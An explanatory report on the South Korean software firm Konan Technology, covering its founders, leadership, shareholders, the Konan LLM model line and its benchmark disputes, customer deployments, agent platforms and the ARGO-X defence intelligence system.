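# Konan Technology, its leadership and the Konan LLM

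## Who founded Konan Technology, and who runs it now?

Konan Technology is a South Korean software company based in Seoul. It sells mostly to companies and public bodies. Its main programs search, analyse and write text, and a smaller line recognises faces and objects in video. Kim Young-sum (김영섬), one of the founders, has been chief executive since 1999. The company's shares have traded since July 2022 on KOSDAQ, the Korean stock market for smaller and younger companies. It launched its own large language model, Konan LLM, in August 2023. The company had 190 employees in May 2026, according to its *Company Introduction* (2026).

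A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, often part of a word, which lets it write and answer questions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned; 13.1B means 13.1 billion parameters. A base model is trained on general text, and its developers or others can train it further to make new models. Konan sells most of its software on-premise, meaning it runs on the customer's own machines rather than on a server reached over the internet. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of documents and the model answers from the results. RAG suits Konan because document search was its main business for two decades before it had a model.

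### From study group to company

Konan is short for Korean Natural Language Analysis. KONAN was a study group on Korean language processing and search, led by researchers and professors from the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory. By Konan Technology's account, members including Kim, Yang Seung-hyun and Yoon Deok-ho founded the company in 1999. Portal sites were multiplying, and the group thought someone would have to make all that material searchable. They wanted to improve full-text search by analysing the language, and to let people search a video by the characters and subtitles in it, not only by its title.

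Korean takes more work to search than English because it attaches particles and endings to words. The same noun appears in many forms, and a program that compares whole words will miss many of them. The usual solution is to first split each word into its smallest meaningful parts, and the study group worked on this kind of problem.

Konan Technology was founded on 17 April 1999 and took its present name, a respelling of the original, in May 2001. Both dates come from its annual report (*사업보고서*) for 2025, filed on 23 March 2026.

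Kim took all three of his degrees, in electronic communications, at Hanyang University. He was a senior researcher at ETRI from September 1989 to January 1997. For about five of those years, from January 1991 into 1996, he was also a visiting researcher at Bellcore, the laboratory shared by the American regional telephone companies. Konan's annual report dates his doctorate to February 1989 in one table and February 1985 in another. The 1989 date is almost certainly right. The second table would mean that Kim, born in 1959, finished his first degree at eighteen, and its dates for his doctorate and master's appear to be the first table's dates for his master's and first degree.

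KoreaWho's *Kim Young-sum*, an online profile, says Kim founded the company with researchers from ETRI. That is a fair description of the circle they came from, but it is less accurate about where they were working just before Konan. Yang came straight from ETRI, where he had worked since October 1997, after a doctorate in computer engineering at Seoul National University. Kim had left ETRI more than two years earlier. Yoon was an associate professor at Hannam University until August 2000, and Konan dates his work at the company from that September.

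English-language pages spell the chief executive's name differently. Konan uses both Kim Young-sum and Young-Sum Kim. "Young-seop" also appears, but it transcribes a different Korean name.

### Search, television and Pulse K

In its first year the company released Text Search CJK, a search engine for Korean, Japanese and Chinese text, along with TopicFinder, which identifies a document's topic, and ImageFinder, which searches pictures. Konan got its commercial break through Empas, then a Korean search portal. It signed a partnership with the portal's operator in December 2000 and built the Empas XP search engine the following year.

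Konan then moved into video, releasing DigitalArc, a system for managing multimedia archives, in 2003. The broadcaster SBS used it to move its news production from analogue to digital, and Yoon led that work. Konan Technology's April 2025 brochure dates the start of the SBS digital newsroom to 2004. Konan calls it the first digital newsroom project in Korea, but the company is the only source for that claim.

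In November 2006 SK Communications, the company behind the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, took a 29.5% stake in Konan. A year later Konan was supplying the search for both services, and by the end of 2007 it had worked on three of the country's busier websites. The SK group is still a shareholder.

Pulse K opened as a commercial service in April 2012. It collects and analyses news and social media posts as they appear, for customers who want to know what people are saying about a product, a policy or a company. In its *주주총회소집공고* (2022), a notice to shareholders, Konan Technology said that Pulse K sorts text into fourteen emotions, while rivals mostly sorted it only into positive and negative. The company said Pulse K also looks for weak signals, meaning topics that few people have mentioned yet.

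Pulse K never made up a large share of sales. In 2021, the last full year before the stock market listing, it accounted for about 6%, while search still accounted for just over half. The sales figures below come from Konan Technology's annual report.

| Product | On sale since | What it does | Sales in 2021 (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konan Search | 2000 | Searches documents, images and video | 9,199 |
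| Konan Watcher | 2004 | Recognises people, objects and scenes in video | 2,669 |
| Pulse K | 2012 | Monitors and analyses online media | 1,148 |
| Konan Analytics | 2013 | Finds patterns in a customer's own text and data | 2,757 |
| Konan Listener | 2017 | Turns speech into text | 203 |
| Konan Chatbot | 2018 | Answers questions from customers and staff | 1,873 |

In the 2022 notice, Konan estimated its share of search sales among five Korean vendors at 24.7% for 2021, well behind the leader's 43.4%. The estimate is partly guesswork, because Konan had to assume how much of three rivals' revenue came from search. It had more reliable data for sales through the state procurement agency's online mall, where it ranked first in 2021 with 50.8%, up from 29.0% the year before. But that whole market was worth under 7 billion won, so a few contracts could change the shares considerably. Konan appears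 to have been one of two leading suppliers, and stronger with public bodies than with private firms.

This history left the company with several things an LLM developer needs, including text, because a service that collects text from the Korean web every day accumulates material for training a Korean model. Konan Technology says it moved quickly after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 because of its training data and computing equipment. It calls both "unparalleled" but gives no measurements to support this.

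It also had tools for Korean. In the 2022 notice, Konan reported a dictionary of 6.16 million entries for splitting words into their parts, and a program that did the splitting with 99.06% accuracy. The notice also describes Konan's vector search, which turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looks for passages with similar lists. It can therefore find a relevant document that shares no words with the question. Konan, which sells the software, wrote that its version ran from disk and could handle billions of items, while competitors held everything in memory and could handle only millions. Many RAG systems use vector search as their first step, and Konan had it before it had an LLM.

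Konan also had many existing customers to whom it could sell a new product. Banks, ministries and public corporations hold documents that they can't or won't send to an outside server, and Konan was already installing software inside their networks. Its 2025 brochure lists KB, the banking group, as a search customer since 2007, and the National Tax Service as a user of its chatbot for tax questions. The brochure is inconsistent about the total, giving 2,900 customers on one page and 2,500 on the next.

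### The present leadership

Kim has led the company since it was founded and also chairs the board. In December 2024 he received a state decoration, the Silver Tower Order of Industrial Service Merit, for contributions to the software industry. Shareholders re-elected him, Yang and Yoon as directors in March 2024, for terms that run into 2027.

On 5 January 2026, Konan announced that Yang would move from chief technology officer (CTO) to chief operating officer (COO), according to Digital Today's *Konan Technology Vice President and COO Yang Seung-hyun*. He had led development of the Konan Search engine and K language, the company's in-house programming language. Over the previous three years he had also been CTO of the mobile operator SK Telecom, where he worked on language models and AI infrastructure. The arrangement was unusual because SK Telecom is Konan's second-largest shareholder.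 It had apparently ended by the end of 2025, since Konan's list of directors with outside posts at that date does not include Yang.

Since the change, Yang has done much of the public speaking about strategy. In a September interview with Edaily, *“AI 1등·10등 차이 없다”…코난테크놀로지가 ‘AX 수주’에 올인한 이유* (2026), he argued that in real work the gap between the best AI model and the tenth best is only like that between 99 points and 98. AX in the headline stands for "AI transformation", the Korean industry's term for reorganising work around AI. A week later, Kim opened the company's annual AI event and Yang gave the keynote, Lee Na-yeon reported in ZDNet Korea's *김영섬 코난테크 대표 "공공서 쌓은 AI 신뢰, 제조 현장으로 확대"* (2026). Yang told the audience that AI transformation has to begin with the workflow, not the model. That position is convenient for a company of 190 people that competes with far larger developers, but it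 may still be right.

The new CTO is Choi Jeong-ju (최정주), a specialist in computer graphics. He worked at ETRI from 1997 to 2000 and taught at Ajou University for two decades. He joined Konan's board as an outside director in August 2021, then gave up that seat in March 2022 to become an executive. In October 2025, Konan Technology's leadership page still listed Yang as CTO and Choi as an executive director in charge of digital twins (computer simulations of physical equipment). The annual report of March 2026 lists Choi as CTO. He presumably took over when Yang moved in January, although the report gives him the title for his whole time as an executive, from April 2022. He still held the post on 19 October 2026, when he attended the signing of a research agreement with a Seoul university (Lee, 2026, *코난테크, 서울과기대와 국방 AI 개발하고 인재 키운다*).

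Yoon, who used to head the company's vision AI laboratory, is now a research fellow. He remains a vice president and a board member. The change probably came in 2025, when the number of laboratory heads in Konan's staff table fell from two to one. Another table in the same annual report still lists Yoon as head of the laboratory and Yang as CTO, but those entries appear to be out of date.

One level down, Do Won-cheol is responsible for the language model day to day. He heads the LLM group and has been at Konan since 2011. In August 2026 the company reorganised to bring its researchers closer to the units that sell to defence and manufacturing customers, according to Lee (2026) in *코난테크, 국방·제조 조직 개편…AI 참모·명장 구현한다*.

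### Who owns it

Konan listed on KOSDAQ on 7 July 2022 under the code 402030. It used a special track for technology companies, for which two assessment firms had graded its technology AA and A in November 2021. Kim agreed not to sell his shares for two years, one year more than the rules required.

He remains the largest shareholder. At the end of 2025 he held 22.88%, Yang 6.72% and Yoon 5.07%. Together with other executives and related parties, they held 36.86%. SK Telecom and the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) are shareholders as well as partners, with 18.85% and 7.10%. About 33,800 small shareholders own most of the rest. The three founders hold less than a majority, but more than the two corporate investors combined.

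SK Telecom's and KAI's percentage stakes have been shrinking because Konan Technology has issued new shares, mainly in an offering that its board approved in July 2025. Neither company has sold any shares since June 2024, when Konan's *Investor Relations* page listed SK Telecom at 20.7% and KAI at 7.8%. Kim put about 2.7 billion won into the 2025 offering, while SK Telecom and KAI put in nothing. Their purchases from Konan made up only roughly 2% of its sales in 2025.

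They exert influence through the board instead. At the end of 2025, the board had six members: the three founders, one manager each from SK Telecom and KAI, and an outside director who had worked at SK Telecom until December 2024. The SK Telecom manager, Lee Jong-min, attended one of the five board meetings that year, at which the board approved the share offering. As his term was ending, Konan nominated Kim Tae-yoon, who leads SK Telecom's development of Korean language models, for election to the board in March 2026.

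## How is Konan LLM built, and how good is it?

Konan says it trained its early language models from scratch, largely on text it had collected itself. It later made a small downloadable model by training a Chinese model further in Korean. It is less clear how Konan built ENT-11, its main model of 2025.

Konan Technology began work on Konan LLM in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to the timeline on the *Konan LLM* product page. That month the company ordered H100s, then Nvidia's newest chips for training AI. They arrived in June 2023, and Konan finished training its 13.1B model in July. Konan itself is the source for the claim that both the order and the delivery were the first in Korea.

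| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1B model | August 2023 | 13.1B | 492B (284B Korean) | 4K |
| 41B model | December 2023 | 41B | 700B (322B Korean) | 4K |
| ENT-11 | March 2025 | 32B | Not stated | 128K |
| OND (downloadable version) | By July 2025 | 4.0B | 36,000B by Alibaba, plus Konan's Korean text | Not stated |
| Agent model | By May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

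### Many tokens, few parameters

Konan Technology's *Konan LLM 대규모 언어모델*, a brochure for the 13.1B and 41B models, describes the strategy as many tokens and few parameters. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. For the 13.1B model that gives

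6 × 13.1 billion × 492 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²² operations.

Konan trained the model on about 38 tokens per parameter. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind estimated that about 20 is best for a fixed amount of training computation. At that ratio, the same computation would have trained a model with about 18 billion parameters on 360 billion tokens. That model would probably have been slightly better, but it would have needed over a third more memory and computation to run. Konan's customers run the model on machines they buy themselves, so it made sense to give up a little quality for a smaller model.

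The 41B model doesn't fit the slogan. It was trained on only 17 tokens per parameter, although its training took about 4.5 times as much computing. Of the 208 billion tokens that Konan added, 38 billion were Korean, which may mean that good Korean text was running short. According to the brochure, the selected Pulse K material contains about 2 billion documents. Even if every Korean token came from those, the average document would be about 160 tokens long, or a quarter of a page by the brochure's conversion. That length seems more typical of news briefs and social media posts than of the specialist documents the brochure emphasises.

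The training dates are plausible if Konan had about eighteen H100s running throughout June and July 2023, or had started earlier on older chips. One H100 working at 40% of its peak speed would take about 1,100 days to do 3.9 × 10²² operations. The timeline doesn't include the number of chips Konan used.

Konan also advertised that the 13.1B model could run on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights alone take up 26 GB, so Konan must have compressed them, and the brochure mentions slimming the model down for this card. The standard method is to store each number less precisely. At 8 bits the weights shrink to 13 GB, which leaves room for the text the model is processing, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The brochure gives no figure for that loss. Konan recommends two RTX 3090s or one larger card, either of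 which could hold the uncompressed model. For the 41B model, which needs 82 GB, Konan lists four RTX 3090s as the minimum.

### ENT-11 and the agent model

In September 2024, Konan divided its models into three lines: OND for single devices, PRO for professional use and ENT for large organisations. ENT-11 followed in March 2025. It accepts up to 128K tokens at once, compared with 16K for ENT-10. Asia Business Daily's *KonanTech, Ultimate Cost-Effective LLM Surpassing DeepSeek* says 128K tokens equals 128 pages of Korean or 320 pages of English.

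ENT-11 also combines a general mode and a reasoning mode. In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, which helps with hard problems but makes simple ones slow and expensive. Using a separate 32B model for each mode would take about 128 GB of memory for the weights. ENT-11's weights take 64 GB, which fits on one 80 GB H100.

Konan's next model was for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over several steps with tools such as search. It launched by 19 May 2026, according to DigitalToday. It builds on ENT-11's reasoning and connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. It can also turn plain language into SQL, the language of database queries. If a manager asks which branches missed their targets last quarter, the model writes the query, the database runs it, and the model explains the result. Do Won-cheol of the LLM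 group described the model as a "brain" for complex tasks. Konan also planned to let a person step in at key decisions.

Konan Technology's *Konan LLM 제품소개서*, a product presentation, describes how several agents divide a longer task. One plans the work and another decides which one acts next. A research agent searches the web, a file agent reads the customer's documents, and a reporting agent writes up the findings. The presentation's example is a question about how South Korea's government should respond to American tariffs.

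The same presentation lists an ENT-20 and a PRO-20 without sizes or scores. ENT-20 could be the agent model, since the presentation also covers MCP and database queries, but Konan doesn't say so there, and DigitalToday doesn't give the agent model a number. More recent news has been about the software around the models. Edaily's *코난테크놀로지, 통합 엔터프라이즈 AI 플랫폼 ‘Agent-X’ 론칭* (2026) reports that Konan launched Agent-X, a platform with about forty ready-made agents, in August 2026. Lee (2026), in *코난테크, 3분기 매출 52% 감소…영업손실 확대*, reports that the company's development work that November centred on Agent-X and its RAG platform, and mentions no new base model.

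### A Korean model on a Chinese base

By 21 July 2025, Konan had put a version of OND on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the model's page, Konan Technology's *Konan-LLM-OND*, Konan started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Konan changed that model in three steps.

Konan began with the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. If a Korean word isn't on the list, the software breaks it into smaller pieces. Konan added Korean tokens so that a single token could represent more whole words, or larger parts of them. Each new token needs its own set of numbers, which Alibaba had never trained, so Konan continued the pre-training on a large body of Korean text. Finally, it tuned the model on Korean instructions paired with good answers, so that it would do what users asked and not merely continue their text.

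Konan says its model needs about 30% fewer tokens than Qwen3 for Korean text, so a passage that takes Qwen3 1,000 tokens takes about 700. Because the model writes one token at a time, it finishes a Korean answer in fewer steps. The same input limit also holds about 43% more Korean text. This is a real improvement for a model meant to run on a PC.

The scale of Qwen3's training also helps explain why Konan didn't start from scratch. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. By the same six-operations rule, the 4B model took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations to train, five times as many as Konan's own 41B model and 22 times as many as the 13.1B.

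The company's sales material is less specific about the model's origins. Konan Technology's *코난LLM e브로슈어* (2025) dates from August, after the Qwen base was public, but still introduces Konan LLM as "self-developed generative AI" and includes OND in the line-up. The product page calls Konan LLM "independently developed". In July, Financial News quoted Kim as saying that Konan had started developing its foundation model itself in December 2022.

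"Self-developed" seems a fair description of the 13.1B and 41B models. In answer to a question about their base, the early brochure states that Konan developed them itself using the standard Transformer design, and it gives their token counts. The term is misleading for the downloadable OND, because Alibaba did most of the training. Konan disclosed this on Hugging Face, and Alibaba's licence allows it. The OND in the 2024 line-up must have been a different model, since Alibaba's Qwen3, on which the downloadable one is based, came out only in April 2025.

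Konan's product page and presentation don't name a base model for ENT-11 or give the number of tokens it was trained on. Asia Business Daily reported that it was pre-trained on more Korean tokens than Qwen, Llama, Gemma or DeepSeek. That could be true whether Konan trained the model from scratch or further trained someone else's base model. OND's origin doesn't show which it did, because OND is a much smaller model that came out later.

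### The comparison with DeepSeek

When Konan launched ENT-11, it compared it to R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Konan's shares were up 24.5% on the morning of 26 March.

The comparison used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, mathematics, coding, information extraction, science and technology, and the humanities. Its designers had GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten. Konan ran the English version, then translated and corrected the questions to make a Korean one. ENT-11 scored 4.75 percentage points higher on average than a 32B version of R1 in English and 5.38 points higher in Korean. It was about level overall with the full 671B-parameter R1 and better at coding.

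All of these are Konan's own results, and neither the news report nor the company's presentation identifies who or what marked the answers. A model used as a marker has its own biases and may, for example, score longer answers higher. If Konan converted marks out of ten into percentages, its lead was about half a mark. With only ten questions per category, a few answers could change which model came out ahead in any category. The 32B version of R1 is also weaker than its name suggests, because DeepSeek made it by training an older Qwen model on R1's output.

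The product page describes ENT-11 as "excelling over DeepSeek-R1 in eight categories", whereas the launch results showed the two models performing about equally.

Kim pointed out that ENT-11 was about twenty times smaller than R1. This is true of the memory it needs, which matters most to Konan's customers. At 8 bits per parameter, the full R1 needs about 671 GB, more than eight H100s can hold. The ratio is a poor guide to computing needs, however, because R1 uses only about 37B of its parameters for each token. If ENT-11 uses all 32B of its own, as most models of that size did at the time, the two need similar amounts of computing per token.

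Konan's presentation also shows both 32B models attempting a question about contract penalties from the Korean university entrance exam. ENT-11 reasons in Korean and picks the right answer. The DeepSeek model starts in English, switches to Chinese and repeats itself without reaching an answer. Konan chose the example, so it can't show how often this happens. Still, the difference would matter to a Korean official who has to check a model's reasoning.

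At the launch, Kim warned about models fitted so closely to particular tests that they do well only on those. He was right, and the warning applies to ENT-11 too. According to Asia Business Daily, Konan repeatedly assessed the model with its Korean version of MT-Bench. If Konan did this during development and kept the changes that raised the score, it could have fitted the model to that test.

### Zero per cent on KMMLU

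One set of Konan's scores received an outside check. The scores were for KMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in Korean with four options per question. Konan Technology first reported 50.6% for OND and 0.0% for Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's own finished model from the same base. It also reported 0.0% for the larger Qwen3-8B. Konan said in a note that the Qwen models often did not follow the required answer format and that their scores were unreliable.

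Guijin Son, an author of KMMLU, objected on the model's discussion page. Each question has four options, so blind guessing should score about 25%, and a score of zero means the marking has failed, however weak the model is. Son asked Konan to correct the figures and offered to help.

Konan Technology checked its logs, reran the tests and apologised. It had found that it wrongly showed the chat models five worked examples before each question and didn't clean up their answers before marking them. A program that checks for the single letter B may well mark "The answer is B" as wrong. Konan Technology had posted new scores by 31 July. In the table, HRM8K is a Korean mathematics test, GSM8K an English one and MMLU an English test of general knowledge. The two IFEval tests check whether a model follows instructions.

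| Test | OND, first run (%) | Qwen3-4B, first run (%) | OND, re-run (%) | Qwen3-4B, re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 50.6 | 0.0 | 54.33 | 52.55 |
| HRM8K | 46.4 | 37.5 | 53.70 | 54.16 |
| Korean IFEval | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.42 | 68.42 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 29.4 | 70.76 | 71.81 |
| GSM8K | 86.8 | 83.9 | 86.66 | 76.57 |
| IFEval | 73.3 | 80.0 | 73.38 | 80.04 |

OND's lead of 50 points on KMMLU shrank to less than two, and its lead in Korean mathematics disappeared. It still clearly beats Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but Konan doesn't explain why Qwen's score fell by seven points in the re-run while OND's hardly moved. Konan also ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. So the extra training made Korean text more efficient to process and perhaps added a little Korean knowledge, but it didn't make the model better overall, and OND follows English instructions less well.

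OND looks stronger against Korean competitors. In the re-run, it beat every other Korean model in the comparison at Korean mathematics, including one with 11.5B parameters. Much of that strength probably comes from Qwen, since Qwen3-4B beat them all too. But on KMMLU, SK Telecom's 7.2B model scored 62.48%, well ahead of OND.

Konan handled the complaint well, but it had published the zeros knowing that something was wrong, and they were fixed only after an outsider complained. Son could see the problem because the scores and the method were public, whereas Konan's presentation shows only a bar chart for ENT-11.

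### First in Korea?

Naver, Korea's largest search company, unveiled HyperCLOVA, with 204B parameters, in May 2021, more than two years before Konan's launch. KoreaTechDesk is therefore wrong to credit Konan with "Korea's first independently built large language model".

Konan itself makes a narrower, better-supported claim that ENT-11 was the first Korean model to combine general and reasoning modes. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which does the same, came out about four months later, in July 2025. The American company Anthropic had released a model of this kind in February, so Konan followed quickly but didn't originate the idea. In June, Asia Business Daily still called ENT-11 Korea's only integrated reasoning model, a description that was out of date by July at the latest.

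Konan also cites its July 2024 listing on Stanford University's Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue that records who made a model, how big it is and what it depends on. The catalogue takes contributions from the public, and a listing doesn't mean that Stanford tested the model or thought it was good. Konan's product page presents the listing as one for "a high-quality Korean foundation model", and Kim has described it as recognition of the company's global competitiveness.

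Korean rivals have since built much larger models than ENT-11. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (Seo, 2026) compares the four models then competing in the government's national model contest. They range from Upstage's 250B parameters to LG's 750B, though each uses only 13B to 37B at a time. Upstage's model accepts a million tokens, about eight times ENT-11's limit. *크래프톤, 자체 개발 LLM ‘라온-1 미니’ 출시…추론 강도 6단계 선택* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model closer to Konan's size, which the games company Krafton released in November. It has 30B parameters, uses only 4B at a time, and lets the user choose among six levels of reasoning. All four contest teams have put their models on Hugging Face, where outsiders can download and test them.

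## Who uses Konan LLM, and does it earn money?

Most of the LLM customers that Konan has named are public bodies, including power companies, the Supreme Court and a provincial government. These customers generally buy the model as part of a system that connects it to Konan's search engine and their own documents. LLM work brought in more than half of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the company as a whole lost money.

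### From question to answer

Konan calls its RAG product RAG-X. If a technician at a power station asks how often to inspect a certain valve, the system checks who is asking and which documents that person may read. It has to do this before the model receives any text, because a model may repeat anything it receives.

The search engine then looks through the documents the technician is allowed to read. It compares meanings as well as words, so a manual that gives an "examination interval" can match a question about how often to inspect. It can also draw on the customer's databases. The model receives the best passages along with the question, then writes an answer and cites its sources. A filter removes personal data, such as a phone number in an old accident report.

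Konan Technology says on its product page that this method minimises hallucinations, the false statements that models generate. It does help, partly because the technician can open the source and check. But it can't correct a bad search. If the engine finds an outdated procedure, the model will probably repeat the old rule and cite a genuine document for it.

Many public bodies keep their work computers on a network with no internet connection. Staff there can't reach an online chatbot, and their employers wouldn't want them to paste court files or plant drawings into one. If a model is installed inside the network, staff can use it without sending those files outside.

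Konan lists "Zero Risk of Data Leakage" among the benefits of ENT-11, its main model of 2025. On-premise installation does reduce the risk, since no text has to go to an outside AI company, but data can still leak in other ways. An employee can copy an answer into a private email, and a thief with a stolen password can see whatever its owner can see. Mistakes in access settings also matter more, because a salary list that has sat unnoticed in a shared folder for years is easy to find once anyone can ask about it in plain Korean.

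Two of the features Konan advertises can add to the risk. The system can consult outside sources as well as internal ones, and a live web search may send words from the question outside the organization. Konan also offers custom training for each customer. Access checks work on documents, so they can't control which employees see information the model learned from a confidential file in training. Elsewhere on the same page, Konan makes the more limited and defensible claim that checking each user's rights "reduces leakage risk".

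### The contracts

| Customer | Won or begun | Value (won) | System and latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Southern Power | June 2024 | 4.1 billion | KEMI chatbot, completed July 2025 |
| Hallym University Medical Center | By February 2025 | Not stated | Jointly developed medical platform |
| Gyeonggi Province | By July 2025 | Not stated | An LLM for the province |
| Supreme Court | July 2025 | 14.5 billion, for a consortium | Support for judges' work, first stage in pilot use |
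| Korea Western Power | August 2025 | Not stated | Wipibot, in service since June 2026 |
| Ministry of Government Legislation | By June 2026 | 1.27 billion | Search of statutes, in development |
| Seoyon E-Hwa | By August 2026 | 1.46 billion | About 20 agents for car-parts manufacturing, in development |

The product page describes the Southern Power contract, which Konan calls the earliest public-sector deployment of a Korean LLM, and the Hallym platform, which it calls Korea's first LLM-based medical platform. The information about KEMI and Gyeonggi comes from chief executive Kim Young-sum's interview with Financial News, *Konan Technology, LLM Technology and Business Experience at the Highest Level* (2025). He also counted more than 20 private-sector projects, including trials. Neither he nor the product page gives a number of users, an error rate or a measured saving for KEMI, although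 Konan and Southern Power finished it well over a year ago.

Three customers described their systems at Konan's annual AI event on 9 September 2026, according to *코난테크놀로지 '일하는 AI' 법률·발전·제조 현장으로 '확장'* (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026). Jang Seung-gyu of Korea Western Power presented Wipibot (위피봇), which answers questions using about a million internal documents on power generation, safety, company rules and working procedures. Staff use it to ask about safety inspections and past equipment failures, assess risks on site and write up meetings.

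Konan adapted its model and search engine to legal work for the Supreme Court. It mapped legal concepts and the links between them so that searches can follow those links. Separate agents look for similar precedents, find statutes and analyse the points in dispute. The court also wanted controls that stop the system from answering when it has too little evidence. An official from the court's administration said the team had worried more about trust than performance. The official also said that the system is an aid and that people make the final decision.

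Konan is trying to carry this experience into private manufacturing at Seoyon E-Hwa. Jisan Soft runs the project, and Konan supplies and installs the AI. Lee reported in August that the agents will work inside Seoyon E-Hwa's systems for process design, mould development and quality control. Hong Seok-hwan, a team leader at the company, described four agents that will draft test plans, write up corrective measures for quality problems, design assembly processes, and suggest causes and remedies when equipment fails. An employee will accept or correct each draft, and the agents will use the corrected version next time. Seoyon E-Hwa hopes to preserve fifty years of know-how that it could otherwise lose.

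In Choi's account, none of the three speakers gave a measured result. This is less surprising for them than for KEMI, because Western Power had run its service for about three months, the court's system was a pilot, and Seoyon E-Hwa was still presenting plans. They were also speaking at their supplier's event, where dissatisfied customers would not normally appear.

The court contract's headline value of 14.5 billion won is for the whole consortium, and Choi doesn't give Konan's share. In November, Lee listed a court contract of only 1.09 billion won among Konan's main outstanding orders. The smaller amount could be for a later stage or part of Konan's share, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

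Konan is still looking for factory customers. It is due to open a centre in Changwon on 10 December 2026 to help local defence and manufacturing companies find and test uses for AI, according to Kim Dong-won's *코난테크놀로지, 창원에 제조 AX 거점 구축…방산·제조기업 지원* (2026). It is also developing agents with Youngpoong Electronics and taking part in government-backed industrial projects in Changwon's province and in the steel city of Pohang.

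### Agents and the company accounts

In 2026 Konan moved its sales pitch from answering questions to completing tasks. Agent-X, launched on 12 August, comes with agents that search documents, query databases, summarise and translate. Customers can combine these or add their own. Lee (2026), in *코난테크, '에이전트-X'로 기업용 AI 플랫폼 시장 정조준*, reported that a management layer handles agents from creation to operation and can pass different jobs to different language models. So Konan could sell Agent-X to a customer that prefers another developer's model for some of the work.

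Konan says its agents have cut the time spent writing documents by "up to 40–60%" in real workplaces. It named no customer and didn't explain how the reduction was measured. The range is also unclear, since "up to" could refer to the best result in each of several workplaces or to something else.

A month later, in his keynote at the September event, chief operating officer Yang Seung-hyun gave a good reason not to rely on figures like that. He said many companies had noticed individuals saving time, but few had seen any financial gain. If ten people each save an hour a day, they free more than one full-time job's worth of hours. But unless the company takes on more work or spends less on labour, its output and labour costs stay the same, and it also has to pay for the AI. Yang proposed redesigning the work.

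Yang described this as a series of levels, which Lee explained. At level 2, people do the work and occasionally use an AI assistant. At level 3, AI does a team's work, while people approve the result and take responsibility for it. Level 4 links the work of several teams, and level 5 covers the whole company.

In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Yang wanted companies to divide such tasks into steps, with checkpoints where the system tests its work. If a test fails, the system tries again or returns to the last good state. He said being able to see errors matters more than the error rate.

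A simple calculation supports him. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake in about 67% of cases:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate is 82%. Yang has compared the gap between the best model and the tenth best to the gap between 99 points and 98, and without checks a gap of that size grows to 15 percentage points over a long task. If a checkpoint after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent repeats the step until it passes, the two success rates rise to about 98% and 96%. Adding good checks to the weaker model therefore helps more than replacing it with the better one, which is Yang's point. But the result depends on the checks, and a wrong judgement in a legal summary is much harder to catch automatically than a failed database query.

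People have to catch what the automatic checks miss. That may be difficult at level 3, where they see only the finished work and not each step. Checking it thoroughly uses up some of the time saved, but without thorough checks their approval means little. The Supreme Court's official described something closer to level 2, an assistant to people who still do the judging. The court, the most sensitive civilian customer on Konan's list, has apparently not asked for the change Yang recommends so far.

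### Defence

Konan has worked for the armed forces since 2006, when it took on a search engine project for the navy. Lee reported that the company counts more than 100 defence projects since then. On 13 November 2026, it held its fifth defence AI summit in Seoul and publicly showed ARGO-X, a platform for military intelligence analysts and commanders, for the first time.

Analysts receive satellite images, intercepted signals, maps, reports from human sources and public information, often through separate systems. ARGO-X is meant to combine these and show how people, places, equipment and events are connected. According to Lee, it also flags conflicts between sources and missing information. Kim wants it to rival Gotham, the intelligence platform of the American company Palantir.

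Jo In-ji, a manager in Konan's defence business, said ARGO-X should help a limited number of analysts review more material, not replace them. The system attaches sources to each sentence it drafts so that analysts can check whether the material supports the conclusion. Choi (2026) reported in *"평양 인근 병력 움직임 분석해 오판 막아"⋯코난테크놀로지, 'AI 참모' 아르고-X 공개* that ARGO-X presents evidence for and against on sensitive questions.

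Konan demonstrated this by asking whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile within three days. Some news reports suggested that a launch was likely, while an analysis of how often the North had launched missiles before suggested that it was unlikely. ARGO-X set out both sets of evidence and withheld judgement, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *북한 미사일 쏠까 묻자…코난 'AI 참모' 추리 시작됐다*. That is better than false confidence, but a system that always withheld judgement would never be wrong, so the example shows little about how useful ARGO-X is.

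Jo's other example had a known outcome. In October ARGO-X detected a change about 24 metres long in a satellite image of an airfield in Pyongyang, a possible sign of a coming military parade. Comparison with other images and public information showed some movement of troops and vehicles but limited signs of a large parade. North Korea held a celebratory performance that month instead. The conclusion was right, but Konan chose the case after the event, and one success isn't enough to establish an accuracy rate.

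Konan plans to release ARGO-X in December 2026 and to connect it to authorised military data later. Kim told the summit that access to that data is the biggest problem for defence AI companies. None of the reports on the event names a buyer for ARGO-X. According to *"국방 AI 최대 숙제는 데이터"...코난, 정보분석 AI 첫 공개* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), Konan does have a related project under a defence ministry programme, a service that automatically collects and analyses public information.

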